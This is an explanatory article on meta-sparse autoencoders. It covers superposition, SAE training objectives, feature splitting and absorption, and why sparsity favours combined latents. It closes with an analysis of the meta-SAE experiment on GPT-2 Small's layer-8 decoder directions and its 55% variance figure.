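# Meta-sparse autoencoders: decomposing the latents of a sparse dictionary into finer components

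## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of an atomic latent

Meta-sparse autoencoders (meta-SAEs) are a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by studying their internal computations. They build on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. Many researchers hoped these entries would be the basic parts of the model's representations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used meta-SAEs to argue that many of the entries are combinations of simpler parts (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025).

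### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the main list is the residual stream: each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

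$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the attention block, which moves information between tokens, MLP is a block that processes each token separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block's output has been added. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. In GPT-2 Small, the OpenAI model used in the main meta-SAE experiments, the stream has 768 numbers per token.

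A list of 768 numbers is also an arrow in a 768-dimensional space, and a lot of interpretability work starts from the idea that concepts correspond to directions in that space. Word vectors are a famous early example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form. If features 1 and 2 have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, with another term for each additional feature. A feature here is a property of the data or the model, such as "this text is in German".

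Researchers disagree about how far the idea goes. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong version, that everything in the network decomposes this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. An SAE describes every activation as a sum of directions, so treating its output as a full account of the model relies on the strong version.

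The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Length makes no difference.

### Superposition

There is no reason to expect each coordinate of a residual stream activation to stand for one concept, since one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have an identical model with different coordinates. MLP neurons are more promising, because a nonlinear function is applied to each one separately, so the choice of coordinates matters to the computation. Even so, single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and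 colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these extra directions, but the features then interfere, so that when one is present, others look slightly present as well. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because they then seldom occur together.

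Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so a reading of one feature picks up nearly a third of its neighbour's strength. Directions further apart have a similarity of about −0.81, and a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) removes this negative interference. However, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a nonlinear decoder that suppresses small interference also shrinks the values it is supposed to recover.

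Superposition has been demonstrated in toy networks. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. SAE researchers work on the assumption that superposition occurs in these models, and they try to undo it.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers, expands it into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list. In the notation of Leask and colleagues:

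$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The list $f(x)$ has $m$ entries, one for each latent, where $m$ is the dictionary size, or width, and is usually far larger than $n$. Many papers call latents "features", but using separate words lets us ask whether a given latent matches a feature. The function $\sigma$ makes the entries non-negative and sets most of them to zero.

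Column $i$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which one can write $d_i$. When the latent is active, the decoder adds $d_i$ to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's activation:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

A latent's encoder weights detect a feature, while its decoder direction writes that feature to the reconstruction, so the two can differ. In a replication in the comments on *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them. This difference matters for meta-SAEs, which take only the decoder directions as input.

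Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and its average over many inputs is the mean squared error (MSE). The second penalises lists with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some designs include the last term to revive latents that no longer activate on any input.

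The standard measure of sparsity is the L0, the average number of active latents per input. A count does not change smoothly, so penalising it provides no useful gradient for training. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) instead. This penalty also reduces the activation of latents that should be strongly active. In addition, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Designers prevent this by fixing decoder directions at length 1.

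Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small's residual stream. The smallest had 768 latents, an L0 of 35.2 and an MSE of 2.72. The largest had 98,304 latents, an L0 of 43.9 and an MSE of 1.14. The dictionary was 128 times larger and the error was less than half as large, but the number of latents active on a typical token rose by only about a quarter. Researchers can't learn what a latent means from these figures, so they read the passages on which it is most active, or have another language model read them and propose a description.

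Newer designs drop the penalty and set the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, so it uses the same number of latents for a simple token as for a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this constraint in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs. With 4,096 inputs and $k = 32$, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 activations, an average of 32 per input. In their SAEs, some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80.

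After training, there may be no batch to pool over, so the SAE uses a fixed threshold instead. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch across multiple batches. At the same average sparsity, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. Letting the number of active latents vary also suits meta-SAEs, since some of the latents they decompose may have more parts than others.

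### Feature splitting

Researchers choose the dictionary size, and their choice changes what the SAE finds. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer language model, whose MLP layer had 512 neurons. The dictionary with 512 latents, for example, had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. That latent seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents.

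One of the three base64 latents responded most to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They found that it responded to base64 that encodes ASCII text, a distinction they had not been looking for. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents still. Bricken and colleagues named this pattern feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a small one. The narrow latents tend to have similar decoder directions.

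To explain why latents split as dictionaries grow, *Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that there is "some idealized set of features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that a small dictionary covers roughly the same territory more coarsely. This accounts for one broad latent becoming three narrower ones in a larger SAE. But when the paper traced latents for technical writing across dictionary sizes, the result was "more complex than a tree", because latents merged as well as split. The conjecture accounts less easily for a latent with two broad ancestors, which could simply be the combination of both.

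### Monosemantic, atomic, canonical

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.

A latent is atomic if it has no simpler meaningful parts, which is a stronger requirement than being monosemantic. A latent that responds only to red triangles is monosemantic because it detects a single concept, but it is not atomic because that concept contains "red" and "triangle". The usual test of a latent's meaning is to look at the inputs that activate it. This can show that a latent is monosemantic without showing whether it is atomic.

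Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes. One code has a unit for each of the nine colour-shape pairs, with one active per object. Another has a unit for each colour and each shape, six in all, with two active per object. Training an SAE to keep few latents active pushes it towards the nine-unit code. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) compares both kinds of code and favours separate units for interpretability, because a person can then understand a huge number of combinations by learning a short list of parts.

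Pair units can be useful, however. Olah points out that a later neuron reading from them can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles, which no linear function of separate colour and shape units can do. He adds that a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to activations) would find "red" in the pair code even though no unit stands for red. Extracting "red" from a red-triangle latent is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses "red" as a unit.

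Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no necessary feature is missing), and made up of atomic units. Researchers had earlier hoped that neurons or attention heads would be canonical units, but polysemanticity ruled out neurons.

Three findings gave decent reason to expect better from large SAEs. Classical dictionary learning results show that sparse methods can recover the true components of a signal when those components are close enough to orthogonal. Larger dictionaries also included concepts that smaller ones lacked, such as particular chemical elements. Finally, Bricken and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their random seed. The typical latent from one had a counterpart in the other with an activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that SAE latents are not just accidents of training.

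Uniqueness now looks doubtful. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half their latents. But in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue from theory and from experiments on two embedding models that atoms exist and that larger SAEs recover more of them.

Whether latents are atomic affects what people can do with SAEs. In circuit analysis, researchers draw a graph of how some parts of a model influence others as it produces an output, often with latents as the nodes. If a step in the model depends on redness but the dictionary contains only red triangles, red squares and red circles, the graph will show three causes instead of one. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations, has a similar problem. Someone who wants more red but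 has only the red-triangle latent will get triangles too.

The directions that SAEs learn may be basic units, or they may be common combinations that are efficient to store as one entry. Bricken and colleagues had already encountered this ambiguity in separate latents for "the" in physics texts and "the" in mathematics texts. Such latents might be an artefact of training the SAE for sparsity, with the model itself representing "the" and "physics" separately. Bricken and colleagues thought the latents at least partly reflected the model's own representation, because a model with a dedicated unit for the pair can predict the next word more precisely than one that adds the separate effects of "the" and "physics".

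A meta-SAE tests whether an SAE's latents can be broken into finer parts. It is a second, smaller SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first, and it approximates each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. Leask and colleagues found that many latents can be decomposed this way, such as one for Albert Einstein, whose parts include science, famous people and German.

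## Theory and toy models: why sparsity favours combined latents

Training an SAE for sparsity can produce combined latents even when the model stores every feature separately. Leask and colleagues use an example with three colours and three shapes to explain how latents change as dictionaries grow. A small SAE learns six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger SAE learns nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so it can represent each object with one active latent instead of two.

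### The arithmetic of a blue square

Suppose a model gives each colour a direction $c_i$ and each shape a direction $s_j$, with all six directions at right angles to each other and of length 1. If both features have strength 1, the activation for a blue square is $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs it exactly with two latents active at 1 each, so the L0 and the L1 penalty are both 2.

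An SAE with nine combined latents needs only one active latent per input. Decoder directions must have length 1, so the "blue square" direction is $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, and the latent has to activate at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to rebuild the full vector. The reconstruction is again exact, but the L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41. These reductions are the same even when colour and shape are uncorrelated and all nine combinations are equally common, because the loss doesn't reward an SAE for reusing "blue" across three shapes.

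The price is a larger dictionary. Separate latents add up across attributes, while combined latents multiply:

| Objects | Code | Latents needed | Active per object | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attributes, 3 values each | separate | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 attributes, 3 values each | combined | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 attributes, 10 values each | separate | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 attributes, 10 values each | two attributes combined | 110 | 2 | 2.41 |
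| 3 attributes, 10 values each | all combined | 1,000 | 1 | 1.73 |

Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, more than the 98,304 latents in the largest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained. A real SAE therefore has room for only some of the combinations, and giving latents to the common ones lowers the average sparsity penalty most. Fifty separate latents, one for each value, would cover the same objects.

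A combined latent also fixes the ratio between its parts. If blue has strength 1 and square only 0.5, the SAE can activate "blue square" at 0.71 and add a separate "blue" latent at 0.5. The L1 penalty is then 1.21, compared with 1.5 for separate "blue" and "square" latents. L1 therefore still favours the combined latent here, but a TopK constraint does not, because two latents are active either way.

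### Taking the combinations apart again

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents, trained on the nine combined decoder directions, can rebuild each direction exactly from two active meta-latents, one for the colour and one for the shape, each with an activation of about 0.71. The "blue" meta-latent is active for the blue square, the blue circle and the blue triangle.

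This works because the meta-SAE is too small to reach as low a loss any other way. With nine meta-latents, it could give each direction its own meta-latent and activate only one at a time, which would reproduce the original problem in the meta-SAE.

However, colours and shapes are not the only answer. Add any vector $t$ to every colour direction and subtract it from every shape direction, and all nine sums stay the same:

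$$(c_i + t) + (s_j - t) = c_i + s_j$$

For example, let $t$ be the average of the three shape directions. The "blue" meta-latent then represents a blue thing of average shape, and the "square" meta-latent represents how a square differs from the average shape. There are still six meta-latents, with two active at a time, and the reconstruction is still exact. The training objective of a BatchTopK meta-SAE therefore doesn't favour either version.

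An L1 penalty makes the problem worse because it favours a shifted solution over the true one. The penalty is 1.41 per decoder direction for the original colours and shapes, but it falls to 1.29 if $t$ is half the difference between the average shape and the average colour.

The difference between the "blue" and "red" meta-latents is always $c_{\text{blue}} - c_{\text{red}}$, since $t$ cancels. Swapping red for blue in an activation therefore makes the same edit under any of the decompositions, but adding "blue" alone may also change the shape.

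Examples of one feature on its own would settle the question. The activation for a blue patch with no shape gives $c_{\text{blue}}$ directly, and with it $t$. A meta-SAE's inputs are only decoder directions of length 1, so it needs latents for two colours on their own. If one meta-latent has to rebuild a latent for blue alone, $t$ must point along blue. If another has to rebuild a latent for red alone, $t$ must also point along red, so $t$ must be 0. Researchers could also add the candidate "blue" direction to the model's activations and check whether the model's predictions about shape change.

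### Do SAEs learn combinations in practice?

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on data with two sets of two features. Every input contained one feature from each set, and the four possible pairs were equally common. They used a toy network of the kind Elhage and colleagues had studied, which compressed the inputs into two dimensions. The network stored the two features in each set as opposite directions, at right angles to those of the other set. SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned the diagonals between these directions, which represent pairs of features.

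In the first version, both features in an input had the same strength. Of five SAEs with identical settings, only one found any true features. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and penalty strength. When Anders and colleagues then let 75% of the inputs contain just one feature, more SAEs found true features, but not reliably. Penalizing the cosine similarity between decoder directions didn't help, because the angles between the four diagonals are the same as those between the four true directions.

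Readers raised a serious objection in the comments on the post. An SAE is trained only on activations, and in the first version every activation lies on a diagonal. The diagonals are therefore the best description of the data, and the researchers' earlier choice of "true" features can't be recovered from it. One commenter derived the reduction in the sparsity penalty from the blue-square example, a factor of 2 against $\sqrt{2}$. Anders agreed that the first version's dataset had been a mistake.

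The other two datasets are more informative. In one, the strengths vary independently, so the activations fill a square evenly. A typical point then needs two active latents whether the SAE uses the true directions or the diagonals. The average L1 penalty is still lower for the diagonals, at about 0.94 compared with 1.00 for the true directions, so L1 is a flawed stand-in for sparsity here.

When 75% of the inputs have a single feature, the same calculation favours the true directions, at about 0.63 compared with 0.77 for the diagonals. An SAE that still learns diagonals has probably got stuck before reaching the minimum of its loss. Demian Till, whose earlier post prompted the experiment, noticed a similar problem in the first dataset and suspected that two dimensions leave an SAE too little room to escape poor solutions. The experiment therefore supports the sparsity argument only in part,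 because some of its combined latents probably have a different cause.

### Feature absorption

Blue things can be any shape, but many features form hierarchies, in which one feature always implies another. The word "lion", for example, always has L as its first letter. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that hierarchies produce a particular kind of combined latent, and named the effect feature absorption.

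Chanin and colleagues used toy data with four features whose directions were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. An SAE with exactly four latents recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. They then made a single change, allowing feature 1 to occur only together with feature 0, though still in 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 1 now added both features' directions to the reconstruction, and the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present. The SAE still learned features 2 and 3 correctly. It had no spare latents, so combined latents don't require an oversized dictionary.

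Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Call the general feature's direction $p$ and the specific feature's direction $q$, and let $\delta$ measure absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The general latent has encoder direction $p - \delta q$ and decoder direction $p$. The specific latent has encoder direction $q$ and decoder direction $q + \delta p$. When both features are present, the general latent activates at $1 - \delta$ and the specific one at 1, which gives

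$$(1-\delta)\,p + (q + \delta p) = p + q$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the sparsity cost falls as $\delta$ rises. If $P_{\text{both}}$ is the share of inputs with both features and $P_{\text{general}}$ the share with the general one alone, the average cost is

$$P_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + P_{\text{general}}$$

At the frequencies in the toy data, full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof assumes that the specific latent's decoder direction can be longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, as in most SAEs with an L1 penalty, full absorption gives a penalty of about 0.27, which is still below the 0.30 without absorption.

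Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied from input to input, its latent still activated when feature 1 was present, but at 0.22 instead of the correct 1.00. When feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5% of its occurrences, this activation was 0.67. Chanin and colleagues also saw absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE.

The researchers found the same pattern in language models. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent seemed to activate on any token starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A separate "short" latent did. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a linear probe had learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's figure. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent badly damaged the model's ability to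 name the word's first letter. The damage disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, so the model had been using that component. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all.

This makes a meta-SAE's output harder to interpret. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "lion" that has absorbed "starts with L". A meta-SAE would split its direction into an animal part and a spelling part. But the model may already have had two separate features on that token, which the SAE merged to save an active latent. In that case, the decomposition would be accurate, but it would be undoing a fault in the SAE's training rather than revealing how the model builds its concept of a lion. The Einstein latent that Leask and colleagues decomposed has "words starting with a capital E" among its parts, and absorption is an obvious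 possible cause.

The decoder directions can't distinguish an absorbed feature from a real combination, because both appear as sums. Two clues to absorption are that the general latent doesn't activate where it should and that, in the toy model, its encoder acquires a negative component of the specific feature. Chanin and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism about meta-SAEs, and suggest that extensions of the method might solve or reduce absorption. Other researchers have since tried penalties that discourage combined latents during training.

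### Combinations made by the network

The network itself may also need to combine features. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) note that a plain sum of features has no order, so a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck would have the same representation. To distinguish them, a network must bind features together somehow, and the paper surveys ways it might do so.

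One option is to transform one item with a matrix before adding it, so that the pair $(x, y)$ becomes $x + Ay$. If $x$ and $y$ each draw on the same $m$ features, an SAE will tend to find $2m$ directions, because each feature $v_i$ also appears as $Av_i$. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Another option is to multiply the items and compress their outer product $xy^T$ to the size of an ordinary activation. Each pair of features then gets its own direction, so $m$ features become $m^2$ possible combinations. Many would be too rare for an SAE to find. For example, "inspiring architecture" might be too rare to get a latent even if "inspiring" and "architecture" are each common enough.

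The survey notes that the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues already look like this, with one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in writing about poetry. It suggests that a principled way of "factoring" such latents would help researchers find the primitive features behind them. Leask and colleagues cite the survey as predicting that the sparsity penalty causes features to combine, but its argument is about how networks bind features and would hold without that penalty.

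The difference matters because a meta-SAE can factor only some combinations. It looks for directions that several latents share, and additive combinations have them: "blue square" and "blue circle" both contain $c_{\text{blue}}$. Products don't. The similarity between two product directions is the product of the similarities of their parts:

$$\langle v_i v_j^T,\; v_k v_l^T \rangle = (v_i \cdot v_k)(v_j \cdot v_l)$$

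If "blue square" and "blue circle" are represented as tensor products, their inner product is $1 \times 0 = 0$. Compressing the tensor products into a smaller space adds some noise but doesn't create a shared "blue" direction. Echo features pose the same difficulty, since $v_i$ and $Av_i$ are nearly orthogonal if $A$ is random. Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for a single matrix that pairs up many duplicates at once, which a meta-SAE doesn't do. A latent that a meta-SAE fails to decompose could therefore still be a combination.

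### Is a combined latent a mistake?

Smith uses the colour-and-shape example in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* to criticise the whole project of cataloguing features. A wide enough SAE can memorise combinations instead of learning their parts, so a longer catalogue may reflect less understanding. In the limit, the SAE can have one latent for every data point. Smith compares this to Borges's character Funes, who gives each number its own name and can't see why that is the opposite of a number system.

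A meta-SAE partly answers this criticism by looking for the shorter list. But Smith also doubts that decomposition has a natural stopping point. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and the word itself doesn't settle which. Smith argues that the meaning of a unit depends on what the network does with it. For example, a counter inside a loop has a definite role but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so a person reading the passages that activate it would learn little. Splitting a decoder direction into parts doesn't show what the network does with them. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that it should have been bolder, with "is wrong" in the title, and described SAEs as useful mainly for exploration.

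Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a numerical criterion. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits at a given accuracy. A rough upper limit on the bits per input is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each activation's strength and $D$ is the dictionary size. The second part counts the bits needed to say which latents are active, so a wider dictionary carries a cost that ordinary sparsity ignores.

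In a toy model, two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each feature. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent SAE always has the lower L0, but not always the shorter description. If each feature is present in 10% of inputs and they are independent, the two-latent SAE needs about 0.94 bits per input and the three-latent SAE about 0.95. If the features instead occur together in 8% of inputs, with each still present in 10%, the three-latent SAE needs only 0.69 bits. Judged by description length, a combined latent is justified when its parts usually appear together.

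The criterion still favours the combined latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the bits for each latent as if it were independent of the others. This gives 5.5 bits per object for the six separate latents and 4.5 for the nine combined ones, even when colour and shape are unrelated. The sum doesn't account for an object having only one colour and one shape. A code that used this fact would need 3.2 bits in either case, and the only reason to prefer the six latents would then be their smaller dictionary.

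Description length favours separate latents in hierarchies. A standard SAE tends to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that it always takes fewer bits to send "animal" first, and then "bird" only if "animal" is active. At the frequencies in the absorption experiment, this takes about 0.99 bits instead of 1.01 but raises the L0 from 0.25 to 0.30, so a small preference for sparsity would outweigh the saving.

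They also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The narrowest learned small fragments, and the widest learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share. This is the most encouraging result for the criterion, since nothing in the training specified that digits consist of strokes.

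### From toy models to language models

In a toy model, the researchers choose the true features, so they can check whether an SAE has found them. Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2. Toy models can show that SAE training can produce combined latents from separate features, but not how many of a real dictionary's latents arose that way.

The toy model's small size is a further problem. With two values per attribute there are four features and four pairs, so an SAE with four latents can learn either. With 100 values there are 200 features and 10,000 pairs, each of them rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to find the true features in that case, unless two particular features nearly always occur together. Consistent with this, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge found in an earlier, larger toy experiment (*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, 2022) that SAEs could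 recover the features behind their synthetic data. But their results on a small language model differed so much from the toy data that they planned to change the toy data.

Toy features also tend to be unrelated directions at right angles, while features in language models are often related and not at right angles. The post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives the example of the days of the week, which lie on a circle in the correct order. A meta-SAE might split "Tuesday" into a part for weekdays and a part for that particular day, with only a small error, and still miss that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

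## Decomposition experiments: training a dictionary on decoder directions

There is no list of GPT-2's true features to check against, so researchers have to judge the decomposition of a real latent by how much of its decoder direction it reconstructs and whether the pieces make sense to a reader. The forum post *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) described a meta-SAE for GPT-2 Small. Leask and colleagues reported the same experiment, with a few changes, in their 2025 paper.

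### The procedure

The primary SAE has 49,152 latents. Leask and colleagues trained it on 300 million tokens of web text, using the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and about 42 of its latents are active on a typical token. Its decoder is a table with 49,152 columns of 768 numbers each, and this table is the meta-SAE's entire dataset. Training goes as follows:

1. Treat each decoder direction $d_i$, a vector of length 1, as one training example.
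2. Draw a batch of 4,096 directions. For each one, the meta-SAE's encoder computes a score for each of its 2,304 meta-latents.
3. Apply BatchTopK with $k = 4$, which keeps the $4 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}384$ largest scores in the batch, or four active meta-latents per direction on average.
4. Rebuild each direction from its active meta-latents, where $a_{ij}$ is the activation of meta-latent $j$ on direction $i$, $m_j$ is the direction of that meta-latent, and $b$ is a constant vector:

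$$\hat{d}_i = b + \sum_j a_{ij}\,m_j$$

5. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error $\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2$, and repeat with the next batch.
6. After training, replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold and list the active meta-latents for each latent. This list is the latent's decomposition.

The meta-SAE is trained without any text. Its training data include what each latent adds to the reconstruction, but not when the latent is active. Every latent counts equally in training, whether it is active on one token in a hundred or one in a million. Text is needed only afterwards, to describe what a meta-latent means.

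The post and the paper give different training lengths. Bussmann and colleagues trained for 2,000 batches of 16,384 directions, which is about 667 passes, since three batches cover the whole dataset. Leask and colleagues report 2,000 passes with batches of 4,096, which is 24,000 updates, or twelve times as many. One of the 2,000s could be a slip between batches and passes, but the batch sizes differ too. The difference probably doesn't matter much for the examples, since both list the same six parts for the Einstein latent.

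Bussmann and colleagues write that they chose their settings after limited experimentation, based on both reconstruction quality and interpretability. Some of the meta-latents' interpretability is therefore a result of this selection. All the published decompositions come from one layer of one small model. The post mentions encouraging early results from exploratory work on SAEs for the larger Gemma 2 models, but gives no figures.

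### Why the meta-dictionary is small

The 49,152 decoder directions outnumber the 2,304 meta-latents by about 21 to 1. With four active meta-latents per direction, the meta-SAE has $4 \times 49{,}152 = 196{,}608$ activations in total, so each meta-latent helps reconstruct about 85 directions on average.

As with the colours and shapes, the meta-dictionary must be small to find directions that many latents share. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a primary SAE and a meta-SAE together and uses a less extreme ratio of about one meta-latent for every 11 latents (1,800 for 20,480).

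A few meta-latents could still be copies of single decoder directions. A copy rebuilds its direction perfectly, so training might produce one for a latent that resembles nothing else in the dictionary. But even if all 2,304 meta-latents were copies, they would cover only 4.7% of the latents.

Because the meta-SAE is small, many latents have to share each meta-latent, but this sharing doesn't show that latents are composed of finer parts. If the dictionary consisted of families of similar latents, such as a family with one latent for each dog breed, the meta-SAE could learn the average direction of each family. Many latents would share that meta-latent, but it would represent a broader category ("dog") rather than one of several parts. Evidence of composition has to come from latents that use several meta-latents with similar weights, where each meta-latent links the latent to a different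 group. For example, the Einstein latent should share one meta-latent with latents for other scientists and another with latents for German place names.

### What 55% of the variance means

After training, the meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues accounts for 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. The usual definition of variance explained, with $\bar{d}$ as the average of all the decoder directions, is

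$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|d_i - \bar{d}\|^2}$$

Subtracting $\bar{d}$ excludes anything all latents have in common from the meta-SAE's score. The remaining 44.53% is error. If the average direction is close to zero, a typical error vector has a length of about 0.67, compared with 1 for the direction itself. The cosine similarity between a typical latent and its reconstruction is then about 0.74, an angle of roughly 42 degrees. The reconstruction points in roughly the right direction, but it would be a poor substitute for the latent.

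Neither the post nor the paper reports a meta-SAE trained on directions with no shared parts, which is the baseline needed to judge whether 55% is high. The estimates below are rough calculations, not published measurements.

Take a random direction in 768 dimensions and 2,304 random meta-latents. The cosine similarities between the direction and the meta-latents have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The four largest out of 2,304 will typically be about 3.5, 3.2, 3.0 and 3.0 standard deviations above zero, or 0.125, 0.115, 0.110 and 0.107. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so one can add up the squares:

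$$0.125^2 + 0.115^2 + 0.110^2 + 0.107^2 \approx 0.05$$

Choosing the four meta-latents that work best as a set, rather than the four that are best individually, explains slightly more variance. Random meta-latents would therefore account for 5% or 6% of the variance of random directions.

Trained meta-latents would do somewhat better. If the meta-SAE copied 2,304 of the random directions, it would rebuild those perfectly and still get 5% or 6% on the others, for a total of about 10%. A better-trained dictionary might gain a few more points. Both results would be far below 55%, so the decoder directions of GPT-2's SAE clearly share a lot of structure.

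However, some of that structure could be very simple. A language model's activations vary far more along some directions in their 768-dimensional space than along others. An SAE trained to reconstruct them will have decoder directions that favour the same dimensions. Any two latents will then overlap more than two evenly spread random directions would, even if they have no concept in common.

A stricter control would use random directions with the same covariance as the activations, meaning the same amount of variation along each direction in the space. These random directions would concentrate in the same dimensions as the real decoder directions, but they would contain no sparse combinations of parts. A meta-SAE's score on them would therefore measure how much of the 55% comes from this concentration alone.

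The effect could be large. If, for illustration, the directions effectively filled only 100 dimensions instead of 768, the same kind of calculation shows that random meta-latents would explain about a third of the variance, and trained ones more. Without the actual effective dimension for layer 8 of GPT-2, it is hard to tell whether 55% is far above this control or only moderately so.

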